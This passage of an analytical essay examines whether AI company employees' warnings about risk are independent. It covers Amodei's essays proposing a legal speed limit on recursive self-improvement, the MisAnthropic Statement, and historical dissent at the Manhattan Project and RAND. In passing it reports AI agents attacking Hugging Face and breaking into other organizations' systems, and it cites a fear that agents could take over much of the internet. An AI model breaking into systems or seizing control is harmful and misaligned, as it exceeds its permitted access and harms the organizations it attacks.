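Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the fullest version a few days after Coxon resigned. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

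1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to reveal much about how dangerous ones would behave. Researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models, he argued, so an extra year or two would be valuable. This argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and it would apply equally to a complete pause.

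In November, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* why he rejected a pause. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

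The arms controllers Carol Cohn met took a similar view of the arms race. But Amodei and the people who protested outside his company in November were closer than the word "pause" suggests. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, and he wanted a law to limit its speed. In practice, the two positions differ in how much self-improvement the law would allow. A company that waited 90 days each time could still take about four self-improvement steps a year.

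Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's premise that careful work can make the risks very small. If that premise is wrong, Anthropic's good example encourages other companies to race toward a standard that isn't good enough. This is the main disagreement between those who would manage AI and those who would stop it, and people on either side could have reached their opinions honestly. Someone who shares Amodei's premise has good reasons to work at Anthropic and to oppose a halt. The pattern among employees therefore fits the critique, but it would also appear if employment had no effect on anyone's beliefs.

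### The MisAnthropic Statement

According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety led a second public statement the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, and it soon had more than 1,000 signatories. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about, using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and quietly weakening its safety promises while lobbying for regulation that served its own interests.

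Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories included both AI safety researchers and accelerationists. Soares signed, as did Émile Torres, who criticizes both AI companies and AI risk advocates. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said that people who agreed on little else were all worried by a company that had persuaded itself it should dominate for everyone's benefit.

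None of the roughly ninety people listed on the November statement's website gave a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The July letter and the November statement were both about self-improving AI, appeared less than four months apart, and each gathered more than a thousand signatures. Employees blamed competition, while outsiders blamed a company. This difference is good evidence that where people work affects what they are willing to sign. It is weaker evidence about what they believe, since an Anthropic employee who fully agreed with the November statement would still have had strong reasons not to sign it.

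Some of the outsiders who signed also had commercial interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on companies sharing their models, and Igor Babuschkin runs another AI company. Anyone who discounts the opinions of Anthropic's employees because of their jobs should also discount these two signatures somewhat. Most of the academics who signed had no obvious commercial reason to do so.

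Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the charges one by one. A spokesperson later told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". Amodei came closer to a reply in his November essay, where he wrote that a race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also conceded "a real tension", because leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also speeds the field up.

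### Nuclear insiders who dissented

In July 1945, 70 people signed a petition by Leo Szilard asking President Truman to decide personally whether to use the atomic bomb, and warning that an arms race would put American cities in constant danger of sudden destruction. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held the petition back, and Truman almost certainly didn't see it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Szilard lost his place in the project the following year and turned to biology. He had more success after the war, when he helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy.

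The signatories worked at the project's Chicago laboratory, which had largely finished its part of the job. At Los Alamos, where scientists were still building the bomb, the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, discouraged the petition's circulation. A poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that month found that only 15% favored using the bomb in whatever way the military thought most effective. The most popular option, at 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. That wording could cover something close to what happened at Hiroshima. Even so, the poll suggests that many insiders disagreed with their institution, and that people may find it easier to disagree once their own work is done.

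When Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project in 1944, security officers thought he might be planning to give secrets to the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His departure didn't slow work on the bomb, and it couldn't persuade anyone else to leave, because almost nobody knew the reason. He didn't publish a full account until 1985. By then he had helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash in 1995.

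In October 1969, while Daniel Ellsberg was still at RAND, he and five colleagues published a letter calling for the United States to withdraw from Vietnam within a year. RAND allowed it, although many of their colleagues were furious. The six were asking their employer's main customer to stop what it was doing, which no comparable group of AI company employees did in 2026. In 1971 Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war. He faced up to 115 years in prison until a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct. He had also copied documents about nuclear war plans, but he lost them, and he didn't publish *The Doomsday Machine*, his book about the plans, until 2017, when most of those it described were more than fifty years old.

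Dissent is much easier for AI company employees than it was at the Manhattan Project or RAND. Coxon gave up shares and a good job, but he did not risk prison, and his reasons reached the public within hours. If speaking out is easier, more people will do it even if they are no more independent than the physicists were. The larger number of AI dissenters therefore doesn't show that AI companies have influenced their employees' thinking less than those institutions did.

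The effects of the 2026 dissent are hard to measure so soon, and any of the events that followed Coxon's resignation might have happened without it. The day after the resignation became news, the British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence. Amodei published his first essay on pacing that weekend, but he gave faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face as his reasons. In his second essay, he wrote that a White House accord had since encouraged companies to take steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

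### Whether public worry serves the companies

Jones wrote that the debate ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims that the warnings were "marketing hype" by companies about to sell shares. He thought governments should act in either case. Which view is closer to the truth still matters for judging independence, because employees' worry is poor evidence against the critique if it helps their employers.

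The timing of Anthropic's calls for a slowdown has made some critics suspicious. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company called for a possible pause in the summer of 2026, days after it confidentially filed to go public. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, his company was leading the race and preparing to sell its shares. A general slowdown could protect a leader's position. But the companies were also dealing with models that had broken into other organizations' systems, so real alarm would explain the timing just as well.

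Coxon's lost shares don't settle the matter, since most of the people who warned gave up nothing. Whether Hubinger and Marks made a sacrifice by posting depends on the disputed question of whether talk of extinction helps or hurts Anthropic. They gained if it makes the company look powerful and raises its value, but took a risk if it frightens customers and invites regulation.

Anthropic's listing makes that question easier to study. Researchers can measure how the shares move on days when an unexpected warning appears, after subtracting the movement that the wider market would explain:

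$$\text{unexplained return} = R_{\text{Anthropic}} - \beta\, R_{\text{market}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the shares usually follow the market. If the unexplained return is usually positive after warnings, investors think public worry is good for the company. It would take many warnings to get a clear answer, and the result would not reveal anyone's motives.

Other evidence would help show whether the worry about AI risk is promotional, whether it is sincere but employees' jobs limit the remedies they consider, or whether their jobs make little difference.

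| Evidence | Worry is promotion | Sincere, but position limits remedies | Position matters little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous estimates of the danger by staff | Lower than public ones | Similar | Similar |
| Former staff's views on a halt, once they have sold their shares | Little change | More favorable than before | Little change |
| Leaders' warnings in the years after the listing | Fewer, unless they still help sales | Continue | Continue |
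| Rules that cost the company more than its rivals | It opposes them | It delays or weakens them | It supports those that reduce risk |

The little that is known counts against the claim that warnings about AI risk are purely promotional. Nathan Calvin's October list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces, included a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". A company using fear to sell its products would be unlikely to play down its best example. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The episode is easier to explain as an institution protecting itself, which is closer to what critics of the defense intellectuals had in mind.

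The dispute over state law reflects better on Anthropic. The company's draft federal bill, which leaked in the autumn, would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. In November Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Criticism may have changed the company's mind, or the leak may have embarrassed it. Either way, the later position exposes Anthropic to more regulation than the earlier one, and lobbying records over the next year should show whether the company pushes for it.

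Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. This promise is harder to check because it depends on what the company's leaders believe. They could make it testable by publishing in advance what evidence would change their minds and letting evaluators with no shares in the company judge whether that evidence had appeared.
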